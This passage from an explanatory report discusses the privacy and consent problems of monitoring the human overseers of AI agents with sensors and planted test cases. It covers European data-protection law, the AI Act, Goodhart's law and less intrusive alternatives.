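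An employer can also make vigilance easier by choosing an AI whose failures are more predictable. The Wharton summary recommends systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

### Worker privacy and consent

Sensors and planted test cases can protect the public from an overseer's lapses, but they also put the overseer under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues propose such monitoring, among other measures, and warn that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. For example, an employer could fire an overseer based on data from a camera that was installed to pause an agent when the overseer looks away.

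Asking workers for consent may not solve this. European data-protection law requires consent to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board says in its guidelines that employees usually can't refuse an employer without fear of the consequences. The employer would normally need another legal basis and would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if a less intrusive measure worked as well.

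The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, although its preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion. It also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, so software that detects overseers' lapses could itself require a human overseer.

Surveillance can also make the measurement unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to aim for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught silent defects spent more of their time not typing, but they had no reason to fake this. If an employer rewarded long pauses, a reviewer could open a file and leave the desk. Overseers who expect punishment for a lapse also have a good reason to hide the ones they notice.

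There are reasonable arguments for some monitoring. An overseer of a system that could kill people has a weaker claim to privacy at work than someone who reviews holiday photographs, and airlines already record pilots' voices in the cockpit. Planted cases are less intrusive than a camera or an EEG headset because they reveal only how people handle the work. Employers can announce that tests will happen without saying when. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planted images and still found more of the real targets.

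An employer who uses sensors could process the images on the overseer's own computer, keep only the times of the alarms, and agree with staff that alarms will trigger a pause or a second review but never affect pay or discipline. That agreement would remove some ways of holding careless overseers to account, but it would make people less likely to hide their lapses or cover the camera. Time limits, advance judgements and automated blocking don't require recording where anyone was looking, so employers can introduce them first and then see whether the remaining risk justifies a sensor.
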